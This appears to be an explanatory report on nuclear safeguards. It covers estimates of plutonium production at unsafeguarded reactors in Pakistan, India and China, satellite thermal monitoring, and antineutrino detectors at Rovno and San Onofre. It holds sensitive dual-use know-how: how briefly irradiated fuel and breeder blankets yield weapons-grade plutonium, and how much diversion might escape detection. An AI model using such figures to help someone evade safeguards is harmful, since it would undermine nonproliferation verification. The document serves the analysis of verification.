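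If KANUPP had run at full power all year, with the burnup and efficiency typical of India's similar reactors, it would have discharged about 25 tonnes of fuel containing roughly 90 kg of plutonium. Less than a tenth of that fuel would have contained a significant quantity. American officials believed that Pakistan had built a small reprocessing plant.

Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador to the IAEA, told a Senate committee that the agency could detect a military diversion in Pakistan only with new cameras and more frequent visits. Two former inspectors and other witnesses described a shortage of trained technicians and tight limits on where and when inspectors could travel. Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complained that the agency could not enforce the standards its members had agreed to.

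By 1983 Pakistan had accepted additional surveillance at the reactor, much the remedy Kennedy had described. The new equipment could not show what had happened to fuel before the IAEA installed it. There is no public evidence that Pakistan took plutonium from KANUPP. It built its first weapons from enriched uranium, and to make plutonium it built a separate reactor at Khushab, which started in 1998. Those choices make an earlier diversion unlikely, but inspectors have not established that none occurred.

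### India's separation plan

India never signed the treaty either. It used plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, after which other countries largely stopped nuclear trade with it for about thirty years. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume that trade. In return, India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civil ones.

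*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) analysed the separation plan India presented in March 2006. India then had 22 power reactors running or under construction, not counting its breeder. Six were imported units that were under safeguards or would have to be. India offered to place eight of its own under safeguards by 2014 and kept the other eight outside: Tarapur 3 and 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Kaiga 1 to 4. These eight are all heavy-water reactors, with a combined capacity of 2,350 MW. India also kept its reprocessing plants, enrichment plants and breeder programme outside safeguards, and reserved the right to decide the status of any reactor it built later.

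A reactor's absence from India's civil list does not show that it makes weapons plutonium. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that the weapons programme grew out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". Under the plan, India could leave a plant off the list because of its links with strategic work, even if it did not normally do such work.

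India's Press Information Bureau still included all eight in a list of reactors it published in late 2025. Dawn's *India's nuclear expansion source of concern for neighbours*, which reports on a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, also gives the number as eight. A ninth power reactor outside safeguards, the 500 MW Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, achieved its first chain reaction in April 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India*.

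### What the eight reactors could make

In a July 2006 draft article, Mian and colleagues estimated that India could make an extra 60 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year in its unsafeguarded heavy-water power reactors. Dhruva, the research reactor that now makes India's weapons plutonium, produces 20 to 25 kg a year. The power reactors could make far more than 100 kg a year if they had enough fuel. A single 220 MW unit, run at 80% of capacity with all its fuel withdrawn at a burnup of 1,000 MWd/t, would make about 200 kg a year.

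What limits the estimate is domestic uranium, since India may use imported uranium only in reactors under safeguards. The published article gives enough figures to see roughly how this works. At 80% of capacity, an efficiency of 29% and a burnup of 7,000 MWd/t, the eight reactors need:

2,350 MW × 0.8 × 365 ÷ 0.29 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 340 tonnes of uranium a year

The military research reactors and the enrichment programme use about another 45 tonnes. Mian and colleagues expected India to have 450 to 500 tonnes of its own uranium for all these uses once it imported fuel for its safeguarded reactors and opened a new mine, which would leave a surplus of roughly 65 to 115 tonnes.

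Fuel withdrawn at 1,000 MWd/t has produced only a seventh of its normal energy, so a reactor needs seven tonnes of it to generate what one tonne normally would. The spare uranium would therefore allow India to irradiate about 80 to 135 tonnes briefly. At 0.9 kg of plutonium per tonne, this fuel would contain 70 to 120 kg, close to the draft's range.

An earlier audit, *Fissile Material Production Potential in South Asia* (Nayyar, Toor and Mian, 1997), examined how much weapons-grade plutonium India could have made between 1984 and 1995 in the six power reactors then outside safeguards. Its calculations from published electricity output showed that the six would have used about 730 tonnes of fuel at the design burnup of 6,700 MWd/t. At 1,000 MWd/t they would have needed about 3,300 tonnes in total, allowing for each reactor's start date. India's factories could have made 4,200 tonnes over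 those years, including fuel for the two safeguarded heavy-water reactors.

Reprocessing capacity limited the result of this calculation. The Tarapur plant could handle 100 tonnes a year until 1990 and 150 tonnes a year from 1991, or 1,450 tonnes over the period. Assuming 1 kg of plutonium per tonne, the three authors calculated a maximum of 1,450 kg, more than three times the 425 kg that other specialists had estimated for India's entire weapons-grade stock. They stressed that there was no evidence India had done this, and they did not know whether the refuelling machines could have worked 6.7 times as fast.

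The 1997 figure is an upper limit, and probably a high one. It assumes that the Tarapur plant ran at full capacity on nothing but briefly irradiated fuel, whereas the later article describes it as running well below capacity. It also estimates fuel supply from the capacity of fuel factories, although their output depends on how much uranium is available.

### Electricity, uranium and reprocessing as evidence

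India publishes the electricity output of its reactors, which is the most reliable figure outsiders have. By May 2006 the unsafeguarded power reactors had generated about 149 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours). At an efficiency of 29%, that took about 21.4 million megawatt-days of heat. Mian and colleagues divided the heat by a burnup of 7,000 megawatt-days per tonne to get the amount of spent fuel, and estimated that it contained about 11.5 tonnes of plutonium.

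The burnup in that calculation is an assumption, because electricity output shows how much heat a reactor has produced but not how many tonnes of fuel produced it. If 5% of the heat had come from fuel withdrawn at 1,000 MWd/t, the electricity figures would be the same, but that fuel would have contained about 960 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, compared with the about 650 kg that the two research reactors had made by then.

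Short irradiation uses so much uranium that a country's supply can help indicate how much of it the country could have done. India was short of uranium in the mid-2000s. Mian and colleagues estimated that its reactors and military plants needed about 475 tonnes a year from Indian mines, which were producing less than 300. Many power reactors ran below capacity, and India's Planning Commission blamed a lack of fuel. An Indian official told the BBC in 2005 that the country had enough fuel to last only until the end of 2006. With this shortage, a large programme of short irradiation would have meant losing a lot of electricity.

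A small programme is much harder to exclude. The figure of 300 tonnes a year is an estimate based on mining 2,000 tonnes of ore a day for 300 days a year, with a uranium content of 0.05%. According to the article's notes, the ore may contain only 0.03%, which would reduce the yield to 180 tonnes. The difference of 120 tonnes a year is more than the extra uranium needed to make 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, so the error in the supply estimate could hide the whole programme. Low electricity output is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that India had no uranium to spare or that it supplied its military reactors first.

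Reprocessing limits how much plutonium is ready for use. Spent fuel normally has to cool for some years before it is suitable for reprocessing. On that basis, Mian and colleagues calculated that India could have separated at most 9 tonnes of plutonium from its unsafeguarded power reactors by 2006. They did not know how much it had actually separated.

Estimates of India's potential arsenal depend heavily on whether they include plutonium still in spent fuel. Carnegie Endowment (2016) examined a claim in Dawn that India had material for 2,000 warheads. That number included plutonium in spent fuel, while a lower estimate counted only about 5 tonnes that India had already separated. Carnegie's article supports the approach behind the lower estimate, because plutonium in spent fuel is not available for weapons and India has had trouble keeping its reprocessing plants running.

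The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of specialists, now estimates the separated stock from these reactors at 9.9 tonnes, give or take 5.3 tonnes. That uncertainty equals about 660 significant quantities. The India page of IPFM's *Countries* puts the weapons-grade stock at 0.7 tonnes, give or take 0.16, and attributes all of it to the two research reactors.

That attribution is the standard view, but it may be incomplete. Mian and colleagues note that the first, low-burnup fuel from the unsafeguarded power reactors could have supplied some tens of kilograms of suitable plutonium. They also mention reports that at least one of India's 1998 tests used plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-240. Dawn reports the Belfer Center paper's claim that India has tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, whereas Canadian Nuclear FAQ's *Security and Non-Proliferation*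 calls the use of power reactors for weapons possible but unconfirmed. Published electricity and uranium figures can't settle the disagreement because the amounts involved are too small to show up in them.

### Breeder reactors and the blanket

China is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept safeguards on its power reactors. It has built two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province, each designed to produce 1,500 MW of heat and 600 MW of electricity. China says the reactors are civilian, but the US Department of Defense notes that China has also described the project as a "national defense investment project" (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*).

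A fast reactor uses liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant, so its neutrons stay fast. The core contains highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In a breeder, a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238, surrounds the core. Neutrons that escape from the core turn some of the blanket's uranium-238 into plutonium-239.

The blanket's plutonium is very pure, with little plutonium-240, partly because few fissions occur there and each tonne receives a fairly small dose of neutrons before the operator replaces it. The speed of the neutrons also matters. A plutonium-239 nucleus is about a hundred times as likely as a uranium-238 nucleus to capture a slow neutron without splitting, but only about twice as likely to capture a fast one. Neutrons slow down somewhat in the blanket, so the ratio there lies in between, and plutonium can accumulate with much less of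 it turning into plutonium-240 than if the neutrons were slow.

Albright and colleagues estimate that the part of the blanket around the sides of a CFR-600's core holds over 30 tonnes of uranium oxide, and that the operator would typically replace all of it every year. If the blanket makes 150 kg of plutonium in that time, each tonne contains up to 5 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in a tonne of CANDU fuel withdrawn at 1,000 MWd/t. The blanket's plutonium is probably also purer, with less than 3% plutonium-240, which specialists call "super-grade". Leaving the blanket in for longer would produce more plutonium of lower quality, but it would still be weapons-grade.

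A breeder makes weapons-grade plutonium in its blanket on its normal schedule, so inspectors cannot rely on early withdrawal of fuel, the main clue to diversion at other power reactors. Even a complete record of when the operator changed the blanket would not show whether the plutonium was for weapons or for new reactor fuel.

China has not published how much plutonium the blankets make. Albright and colleagues estimate 130 to 165 kg per reactor each year, based on foreign designs. The upper figure is half the design output of the French Superphénix, which was 330 kg at about twice the CFR-600's power. The lower figure is another specialist's estimate, scaled from Japan's much smaller Monju reactor. Both assume full power and a full uranium blanket. China could get up to 75% more weapons-grade plutonium by mixing the blanket plutonium with a less pure stock.

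India's breeder raises the same problem. Glaser and Ramana (2007), in *Weapon-Grade Plutonium Production Potential in the Indian Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, simulated the reactor in three dimensions and found it could make up to 140 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. That is more than the highest estimate for India's eight heavy-water reactors, and making it requires no extra natural uranium, which India mines in limited amounts.

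For China, a promise to Russia partly takes the place of inspection. Russia supplied highly enriched uranium for the first CFR-600 under a 2018 agreement, which forbids military use of anything produced with Russian materials, equipment or technology. Albright and colleagues worry that the agreement mentions only one reactor and that Russia, which depends on Chinese trade, would be unlikely to enforce it. Hui Zhang, a specialist on China's nuclear programme, has since reported, citing an industry source, that the second unit also runs on Russian fuel. If so, Russia's export rules should cover that unit's plutonium too, but they don't give anyone outside the two governments a way to check compliance.

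China also has the means to separate the plutonium. Lightly irradiated blanket fuel is easier to process than ordinary spent fuel, and China's existing 50-tonne plant at Jiuquan could handle 30 tonnes of it a year. A larger plant in Gansu has started up, according to IPFM's *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026). By November 2024, China had also finished a factory at the same site that could turn plutonium into fuel for the breeders. The factory supports the civilian explanation, although IPFM could not tell whether it was operating.

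### Thermal images of Xiapu

China releases so little information about the reactors that outsiders try to monitor them by satellite. The World Nuclear Association's *XIAPU 1*, a database entry for the first unit, lists no electricity output, so outsiders can't do even the simple calculation that is possible for India.

Analysts can use satellites to look for waste heat instead. At full power, each CFR-600 turns 600 MW of its heat into electricity and discharges most of the other 900 MW into the sea. An ordinary satellite photograph may show water flowing from the outlet. Albright and colleagues found such flows in images from 2024 and 2025 but could not tell whether the reactor was running or the operator was only testing the cooling system. A thermal infrared image is better evidence because it shows whether the water is warm. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) used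 this method in 2021 to establish that a North Korean reactor was operating.

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, analysed thermal images of Xiapu taken in October 2026. Its results are consistent with the second unit running, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*. Chinese sources had told him that trial operation began that autumn, though China had announced nothing. But the two reactors share one cooling-water outlet, so the water's temperature alone cannot show which is on. One reactor at full power would release about as much heat as two at half power. Only both reactors together could release much more heat, but an analyst would need to know the volume of water as well as its temperature to calculate the amount. A reactor in low-power trials would add little heat.

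Steam is a less reliable sign that a reactor is running. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, warns that a CFR-600 may be operating even when no plume is visible, because the gases it vents seldom form visible vapour. She concluded only that at least one unit was probably operating in May 2025, based on the flow of water. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, had earlier seen steam at the first unit and reasonably inferred that it was very likely running. But images of steam could not establish its further claim that China was entering mass production of plutonium for its nuclear expansion.

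Thermal images can also be hard to obtain. Krawec notes that HotSat-1, a commercial satellite with a high-resolution thermal camera, failed six months after launch. Even a long series of images can be hard to interpret. Albright and colleagues found signs of heat at the 821 Plant, an old military reactor in Sichuan that most specialists think stopped making plutonium by about 1990. The reactor may have been running, or the heat may have had another, unidentified source.

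Estimates of how much plutonium the 821 reactor could make depend on its power, which China has never revealed. Outside estimates of the power range from 250 to more than 1,200 MW.

| Reactor | Estimated capacity (kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| India's eight heavy-water power reactors | 60 to 100 | short irradiation of part of the fuel, limited by Indian uranium |
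| India's breeder | up to 140 | plutonium from the blanket |
| One CFR-600 | 130 to 165 | full power, scaled from French and Japanese designs |
| China's 821 reactor | 160 to 200 | peak power of 600 to 750 MW, running at 80% |

All these figures describe capacity, which outsiders can estimate from things that are hard to hide or that governments publish, such as a reactor's size and a country's uranium mines. How that capacity is used depends on what happens to a few tonnes of fuel inside closed buildings. At Xiapu, better thermal images could show how often each reactor runs and so lower the upper estimate of its plutonium production, but not whether the blanket contains uranium, which an operator can replace with steel, or where the fuel goes after it is removed. Inspectors could find out by counting the blanket assemblies and following them to the reprocessing plant, but China has no obligation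 to let them in.

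## Rovno and San Onofre: the first antineutrino monitors at power reactors

Satellite images of a plant like Xiapu can at best show that a reactor is running, but an antineutrino detector can also give evidence about the fuel. Every running reactor emits antineutrinos, no practical shield stops them, and the number a detector registers depends partly on whether uranium or plutonium is splitting. Physicists tested this at two ordinary power stations, Rovno in Soviet Ukraine in the 1980s and San Onofre in California in the 2000s. Both teams needed the plant operator's cooperation because their detectors stood within 25 metres of the core.

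### Antineutrinos from fission

When a nucleus splits, it usually leaves two fragments with too many neutrons to be stable. Each fragment undergoes three beta decays on average. In each decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. One fission therefore leads to about six antineutrinos, and a reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat emits more than 500 billion billion every second.

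Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 split into different mixtures of fragments. The fragments of uranium-235 emit more high-energy antineutrinos, which are the easiest to detect. In their 2019 review, Bernstein and colleagues estimate that uranium-235 produces about 50% more detectable antineutrinos per fission than plutonium-239. As plutonium builds up in the core and supplies more of the fissions, the antineutrino count falls even if the reactor's power stays the same.

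Most reactor detectors rely on inverse beta decay, in which an antineutrino hits a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle:

antineutrino + proton → positron + neutron

The neutron and positron together have more mass than the proton, so the antineutrino must supply at least 1.8 MeV. Many reactor antineutrinos have less energy than that and go undetected. Above the threshold, the chance of a reaction rises roughly with the square of the energy. Detected antineutrinos have an average energy of about 4 MeV, in the range where the antineutrino spectra of uranium and plutonium differ most.

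The target is usually a liquid scintillator, a hydrogen-rich fluid that gives off light when a charged particle passes through it. The nucleus of ordinary hydrogen is a single proton, so the liquid also supplies the protons that antineutrinos react with. The positron produces the first flash almost at once, as it slows down and annihilates with an electron. The neutron drifts until a nucleus captures it and emits gamma rays, which cause a second flash. In plain scintillator, hydrogen captures the neutron after about 200 microseconds and releases 2.2 MeV. Adding 0.1% gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons strongly, cuts the delay to about 28 microseconds and raises the energy to about 8 MeV. Sensitive light detectors called photomultiplier tubes record both flashes.

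The pairing is essential because single flashes from natural radioactivity are far more common than flashes from antineutrinos. At San Onofre, about 10¹⁷ antineutrinos crossed each square metre of the detector every second, but only about 3,800 a day, or roughly one in two billion billion, reacted in its 0.64 tonnes of liquid.

Some false pairs remain, as two unrelated flashes may occur close together. Muons, penetrating particles from cosmic rays, can also knock fast neutrons out of nearby material. Such a neutron causes one flash as it collides with protons and another when a nucleus captures it, much like an antineutrino event. Shielding, an underground site and an outer layer that detects passing muons reduce this background. Physicists measure the remaining background while the reactor is off.

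### The count rate

The number of antineutrinos that a detector counts in a given time is:

N = (N_p × ε ÷ 4πR²) × (W ÷ Σα_iE_i) × Σα_iσ_i

- N_p is the number of protons in the target, which is proportional to the detector's size.
- ε is the efficiency, the share of reactions that the detector registers.
- R is the distance from the core.
- W is the reactor's thermal power.
- α_i is the fission fraction of isotope i, its share of all fissions.
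- E_i is the energy that one fission of that isotope releases.
- σ_i is the average effective target area (the "cross-section") that a proton presents to the antineutrinos from one fission of that isotope.
- Σ means adding up over the four isotopes that matter: uranium-235, uranium-238, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241.

The first bracket describes the detector and its position. The second is the number of fissions per second, and the last term is how detectable an average fission is. The formula holds up to about 500 metres from the core, because farther away some antineutrinos have changed into types that cannot cause inverse beta decay.

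*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* gives typical values for a pressurized-water reactor:

| Isotope | σ (10⁻⁴³ cm²) | Energy per fission (MeV) | Fission fraction at start of cycle | Fission fraction at end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 6.38 | 201.7 | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Plutonium-239 | 4.18 | 210.0 | 16.2% | 39.7% |
| Uranium-238 | 8.89 | 205.0 | 4.76% | 7.6% |
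| Plutonium-241 | 5.76 | 212.4 | 2.7% | 10.2% |

Plutonium already accounts for nearly a fifth of fissions at the start, because most of the fuel has been in the core for a cycle or two. Multiplying each fission fraction by its σ and adding the results gives 6.12 at the start and 5.62 at the end. The same sum for energy gives 203.4 and 205.9 MeV. If the power and the detector stay the same, the count rate at the end of the cycle, as a share of the rate at the start, is:

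(5.62 ÷ 205.9) ÷ (6.12 ÷ 203.4) ≈ 0.907

The count rate has fallen by 9.3%. Most of the fall comes from plutonium's weaker antineutrino signal. The rest, a little over 1%, occurs because plutonium releases more energy per fission, so the reactor needs fewer fissions to make the same heat. The fall varies with the fuel's enrichment and the length of the cycle. The review gives 10 to 12% for a modern light-water reactor, while the Rovno team measured 5 to 6%.

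### Separating fuel from power

A 9.3% lower count could equally come from a drop in power from 3,400 MW to about 3,080 MW, with no change in the fuel. Timing can help distinguish burnup from a power change, because burnup lowers the count by only about 0.5% a month, whereas power usually changes within hours. But a slow, steady reduction in power would look just like burnup.

An independent power reading separates the two explanations. If it shows constant power, the fall must come from the fuel. Reactor operators can measure thermal power to within about 0.5 to 2%, but at light-water reactors the IAEA relies on the operator's declaration because it found its own power monitors too intrusive and expensive to install there. An inspector can use the declared power to test whether the power, the fuel and the antineutrino count are consistent with one another, but must trust that figure to establish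 the fuel's composition.

The other solution is to measure the antineutrinos' energies. Lower power reduces the count by the same percentage at every energy, whereas a shift from uranium to plutonium reduces it more at high energies. Over a full cycle, this shift lowers the count by about 6% to 20%, depending on the energy. The shape of the spectrum therefore gives the fission fractions, which can then be used to calculate the power from the total count.

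Estimating the plutonium in a core takes far more data than measuring the reactor's power. According to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, about 100,000 events would give the power to within 3%, and a million would give the core's plutonium to within 10%, or about 40 kg. The San Onofre detector registered about 460 antineutrinos a day after background subtraction, so it would have needed about six years to collect a million, during which the operator would have refuelled the reactor several times.

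### Rovno

In 1978, the Soviet physicists L. Mikaelyan and A. Borovoi proposed using antineutrinos for nuclear security. Mikaelyan's group began experiments at the Rovno station in 1982. The reactor was a VVER-440, a smaller reactor of the same family as the one at Bushehr, and produced about 1,375 MW of heat.

The group placed its detector 18 metres directly below the core, where the reactor and the building screened out many of the muons. It held 1,050 litres of scintillator containing gadolinium. The central 510 litres, about half a tonne, was the target. The outer layer absorbed gamma rays from outside and caught those escaping from the target. Eighty-four photomultiplier tubes recorded the light.

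The detector counted 909 events a day with the reactor on and 149 with it off, so about 760 a day were antineutrinos from the core. Published figures for the detector's efficiency range from 20% to the 50% given in *Nuclear reactor fissile isotopes antineutrino spectra* (2012). If the liquid was similar to that at San Onofre, using the rate formula to scale San Onofre's 3,800 reactions a day to Rovno's smaller target, lower power and shorter distance gives about 1,900 a day, which suggests an efficiency of about 40%.

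In one experiment, the physicists took measurements over three fuel cycles, for several months before each refuelling, during the shutdown, and for several months afterwards. They could follow the power and quickly tell when the reactor started or stopped. With 909 events a day, random variation alone limits the precision of a single day's power measurement to about 4%. Over longer periods, they determined the absolute power to within 2%, with the main uncertainties coming from the detector's efficiency and volume. *iDREAM* (2021), which describes a newer Russian detector, reports that physicists also used antineutrinos to compare the power of Rovno directly with that of Bugey, a French station.

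The Rovno group also detected the change in the fuel. The antineutrino count fell by 5 to 6% over a cycle, as a simulation of the core predicted, and the fall was steepest at high energies. From the change in the spectrum, the group calculated that the reactor had used up a net 521 kg of fissile uranium and plutonium. The plant's power records gave 525 kg, with an uncertainty of 14 kg.

The agreement is impressive, but the reviewers quote no uncertainty for the antineutrino figure, so the 4 kg difference doesn't show that the method was accurate to 4 kg. Measuring the total of 521 kg consumed by a reactor operating normally is also much easier than finding a few kilograms of plutonium missing from the core.

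### San Onofre

The American team, from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, built SONGS1 to find out whether a simple detector could run unattended at a commercial plant. The detector was named after the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station and operated there from 2003 to 2008. *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*, by Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues, describes it.

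The team installed the detector in the tendon gallery of Unit 2, a ring-shaped tunnel from which workers inspect the steel cables that reinforce the reactor building. The gallery is about 10 metres underground and 24.5 metres from the core. Many commercial reactors have a tendon gallery, and plant staff rarely need to enter it. The station's other reactor, 149 metres away, contributed only about 3% of the antineutrinos.

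SONGS1 held 0.64 tonnes of scintillator, left over from an earlier physics experiment, in four steel cells, each with two photomultiplier tubes. About half a metre of water or polyethylene surrounded the cells, with muon detectors on five sides. A computer analysed the data and sent out the results by modem.

The team accepted a low efficiency in return for this simplicity. It estimated that the detector registered 55% of the positrons and 40% of the neutrons, that the electronics recorded 59% of the pairs, and that 83% of the liquid was usable:

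0.55 × 0.40 × 0.59 × 0.83 ≈ 11%

The predicted count was therefore about 407 of the 3,800 reactions a day, give or take 75. SONGS1 recorded 564 events a day with the reactor at full power and 105 with it off. *Reactor Monitoring with Neutrinos* (2007) gives the difference as 459, give or take 16, which agrees with the prediction. Rovno's detector had a smaller target and a much less powerful reactor, but it counted more antineutrinos because it was nearer the core and several times as efficient.

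SONGS1 could confirm a shutdown or a restart within five hours, with 99% confidence. The computer added up the evidence hour by hour until it was strong enough to show whether the reactor was on or off. A 20% change in power took 15 to 20 hours to detect. *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008) puts the precision of the power measurement at about 8% for one day's data and 3% for a week's. The detector measures power only relative to an earlier value, which somebody has to establish by other means.

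The team needed months of data to measure the change in the fuel. In *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel*, Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) used 30-day averages of the daily count from the last seven months of one fuel cycle and the first six of the next. They left out one of the detector's four cells because its energy calibration drifted. The count fell by about 10% over a cycle, while the detector's response was stable to about 1%. At the refuelling, the operator replaced fuel containing about 250 kg of plutonium-239 with fresh fuel containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235, and the daily count rose by about 35.

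The jump gives a rough estimate of the smallest fuel swap SONGS1 could have detected. In simulations, the team found that the detector would catch a sudden change of 11.6 counts a day nine times out of ten, with a false alarm once in a thousand trials. By proportion, that change corresponds to about 83 kg of plutonium. The team's own estimate, which also used the declared power, was about 100 kg, or 12 significant quantities.

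*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* gives a lower figure of 40 kg, but that is one standard deviation. Under the thresholds used earlier for plutonium balances, a reliable alarm requires 2.93 standard deviations, or about 117 kg, so the estimates largely agree.

In November 2005, plant staff moved a neutron source in the gallery five metres closer to the detector, which gave the team an unplanned test. The detector recorded 550 more single, neutron-like flashes a day, but no more pairs. The team could therefore see that something nearby had changed without mistaking it for a change in the reactor.

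### The dispute over one weapon's worth

Before SONGS1 produced any data, some of its designers had predicted much greater sensitivity. In 2001, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues calculated in *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors* what a one-tonne detector could do 10 metres from a 3,000 MW reactor. In their example, the operator replaces used assemblies with fresh ones on the 250th day of the cycle. If the removed assemblies contained 8 kg of plutonium, the detector would have an 82% chance of revealing the swap within 30 days, 92% within 60 days and 99.8% within 90 days. It would almost certainly reveal the loss of 30 kg within a month. They described the IAEA's goal as a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg within one to three months.

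In *Detection of Antineutrinos for Non-Proliferation* (2003), Nieto, Hayes and colleagues at Los Alamos were much less hopeful. They considered a large pressurized-water reactor with about 240 assemblies, of which the operator replaces 80 at each refuelling. If the operator also swapped one or two others, which would contain enough plutonium for a weapon, the antineutrino count would change by less than 1%. This would be much harder to detect than the normal fall in the count, which they put at 5% per cycle. Only "gross misuse", such as replacing two thirds of the core instead of one third, would shift the count by as much as 10%. In the abstract of their 2005 paper in *Nuclear Science and Engineering*, they still call the diversion of a significant quantity "very difficult to detect".

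The two teams hardly differ on the size of the signal. Replacing an extra third of the core means 80 more assemblies, so if they shift the count by 10%, one assembly shifts it by roughly 0.1%. The 2001 proposal has a similar rule of thumb: swapping plutonium for uranium changes the count by about half the share of the fissile material involved. A core with 2,700 kg of fissile material would give:

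8 ÷ 2,700 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.15%

The main disagreement is about whether anyone can measure so small a change. At the proposal's assumed rate of about 10,000 counts a day, a detector would record 900,000 in 90 days, leaving a random uncertainty of about 0.1%. A shift of 0.15% is only about 1.4 standard deviations, and a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time would miss it more than half the time. The published 99.8% is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic, and the proposal gives no false-alarm rate.

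Other errors matter more, because collecting more counts doesn't reduce them. The proposal was to compare each day's count with the count at startup, so a constant error in the detector's efficiency would cancel. But it also assumed that the inspector knew the initial fuel and the fission rate precisely from another source. Power measurements are accurate to 0.5% at best, so an unnoticed error in the power could be several times as large as the signal from 8 kg of plutonium. The Los Alamos objection therefore holds on this point for large power reactors.

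Bernstein later published a more modest estimate. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein (2010), in *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*, simulated replacing ten partly used assemblies, containing 73 kg of plutonium, with fresh fuel. Ten real assemblies would probably contain less, since 7 kg per assembly is more than a typical spent assembly holds. At SONGS1's count rate, a 90-day test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the swap only 34% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 2,000 counts a day, which a two-tonne detector with 15% efficiency could record at the same distance from the reactor.

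They also tested how small errors affect the result. With 2,000 counts a day, a 1% error in the declared power could cut the 90-day detection rate from 95% to 23%, though the rate reached 99% over a full 500-day cycle. A 1% drift in the detector could reduce the 90-day rate to almost nothing. Matching the measured and predicted counts during the first 20 days removes a constant bias, but this assumes that the core was normal at startup, and the test then needs about 250 days. The best remedy is to compare the new cycle with an earlier one that inspectors know was normal, which isn't possible for a first cycle.

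Helz, Barrowes and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification*, found a similar order of magnitude for reactors that burn mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium from the start. They assumed an idealized detector many times as sensitive as SONGS1.

| Estimate | Detector | Plutonium removed | Time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
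| Bernstein and colleagues, 2001 | 1 tonne at 10 m | 8 kg | 90 days | 99.8% |
| Bulaevskaya and Bernstein | SONGS1 count rate | 73 kg | 90 days | 34% |
| Bulaevskaya and Bernstein | 2,000 counts a day | 73 kg | 90 days | 95% |
| Helz and colleagues | 5 tonnes at 25 m | about 80 kg | 540 days | 90% |

### Where the method is useful

The optimistic case applies better to small reactors. The core of a research or plutonium-production reactor may hold a fifth or a tenth as much fissile material as a power reactor's, or less, so 8 kg is a much larger share of the total. These reactors emit fewer antineutrinos, as Nieto and colleagues point out, but the detector can often be placed closer to the core.

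Monitoring power can reveal more than monitoring fuel at these sites. The 2001 proposal gives the example of a 10 MW heavy-water research reactor, which makes about 2 kg of plutonium a year. If the operator secretly ran it at 44 MW, it would make about five times as much, and a detector 10 metres away would count 220 antineutrinos a day instead of 50. That increase would be noticeable without a precise simulation. Later studies applied the same reasoning to the plutonium-producing reactors at Yongbyon in North Korea and Arak in Iran.

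At a large light-water reactor, antineutrino monitoring is best suited to checking how the operator runs the plant. A detector like SONGS1 would register an early shutdown at Bushehr within hours, and the evidence would come from the IAEA's own equipment instead of from the Iranian grid. The detector would not reveal a theft from the spent fuel pond or a change in the core's fuel while the reactor was off. Counting fuel assemblies is also far more sensitive, since SONGS1 might not have detected the replacement of ten.

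Knowing a reactor's power can still help to detect plutonium diversion elsewhere. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* cites a study in which a reactor secretly ran at 5% above its declared power, made an extra 8 kg of plutonium, and sent it to a reprocessing plant, where somebody diverted it. The declared accounts would balance without those 8 kg. Adding data from a detector like SONGS1 tripled the chance of discovering the diversion.

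At a CANDU with steady refuelling, the fuel composition should stay nearly constant, and so should the antineutrino count. If the operator switched the whole core to short irradiation, less plutonium would build up and the count should rise at the same power. Briefly irradiating 470 bundles a year, as in the earlier example, would change the core's average composition much less, and the change in the count would probably be too small to detect given the uncertainty about power.

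### Predicting the flux

Inspectors can compare a reactor's antineutrino count with its own earlier counts or with a theoretical prediction. A newly monitored plant has no earlier counts, so inspectors need a prediction, and physicists have had less confidence in the predictions since 2011. Until then, theory and measurement had seemed to agree to within about 2 or 3%. Two new calculations then raised the expected count by about 6%, which meant that earlier experiments seemed to have detected too few antineutrinos. Some physicists suggested that the missing antineutrinos had turned into an undiscovered "sterile" neutrino, while others suspected that the calculations were wrong.

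*CONFLUX* (Zhang, Irani and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods of calculating a reactor's antineutrino emissions. The summation method adds up the antineutrinos from all the fission products, more than 500 of which undergo beta decay, but the data on many of those decays are incomplete. The conversion method infers the antineutrinos from measurements of the electrons that fission products emit with them. Recent measurements suggest that the old electron data, on which much of this work depends, may be substantially biased.

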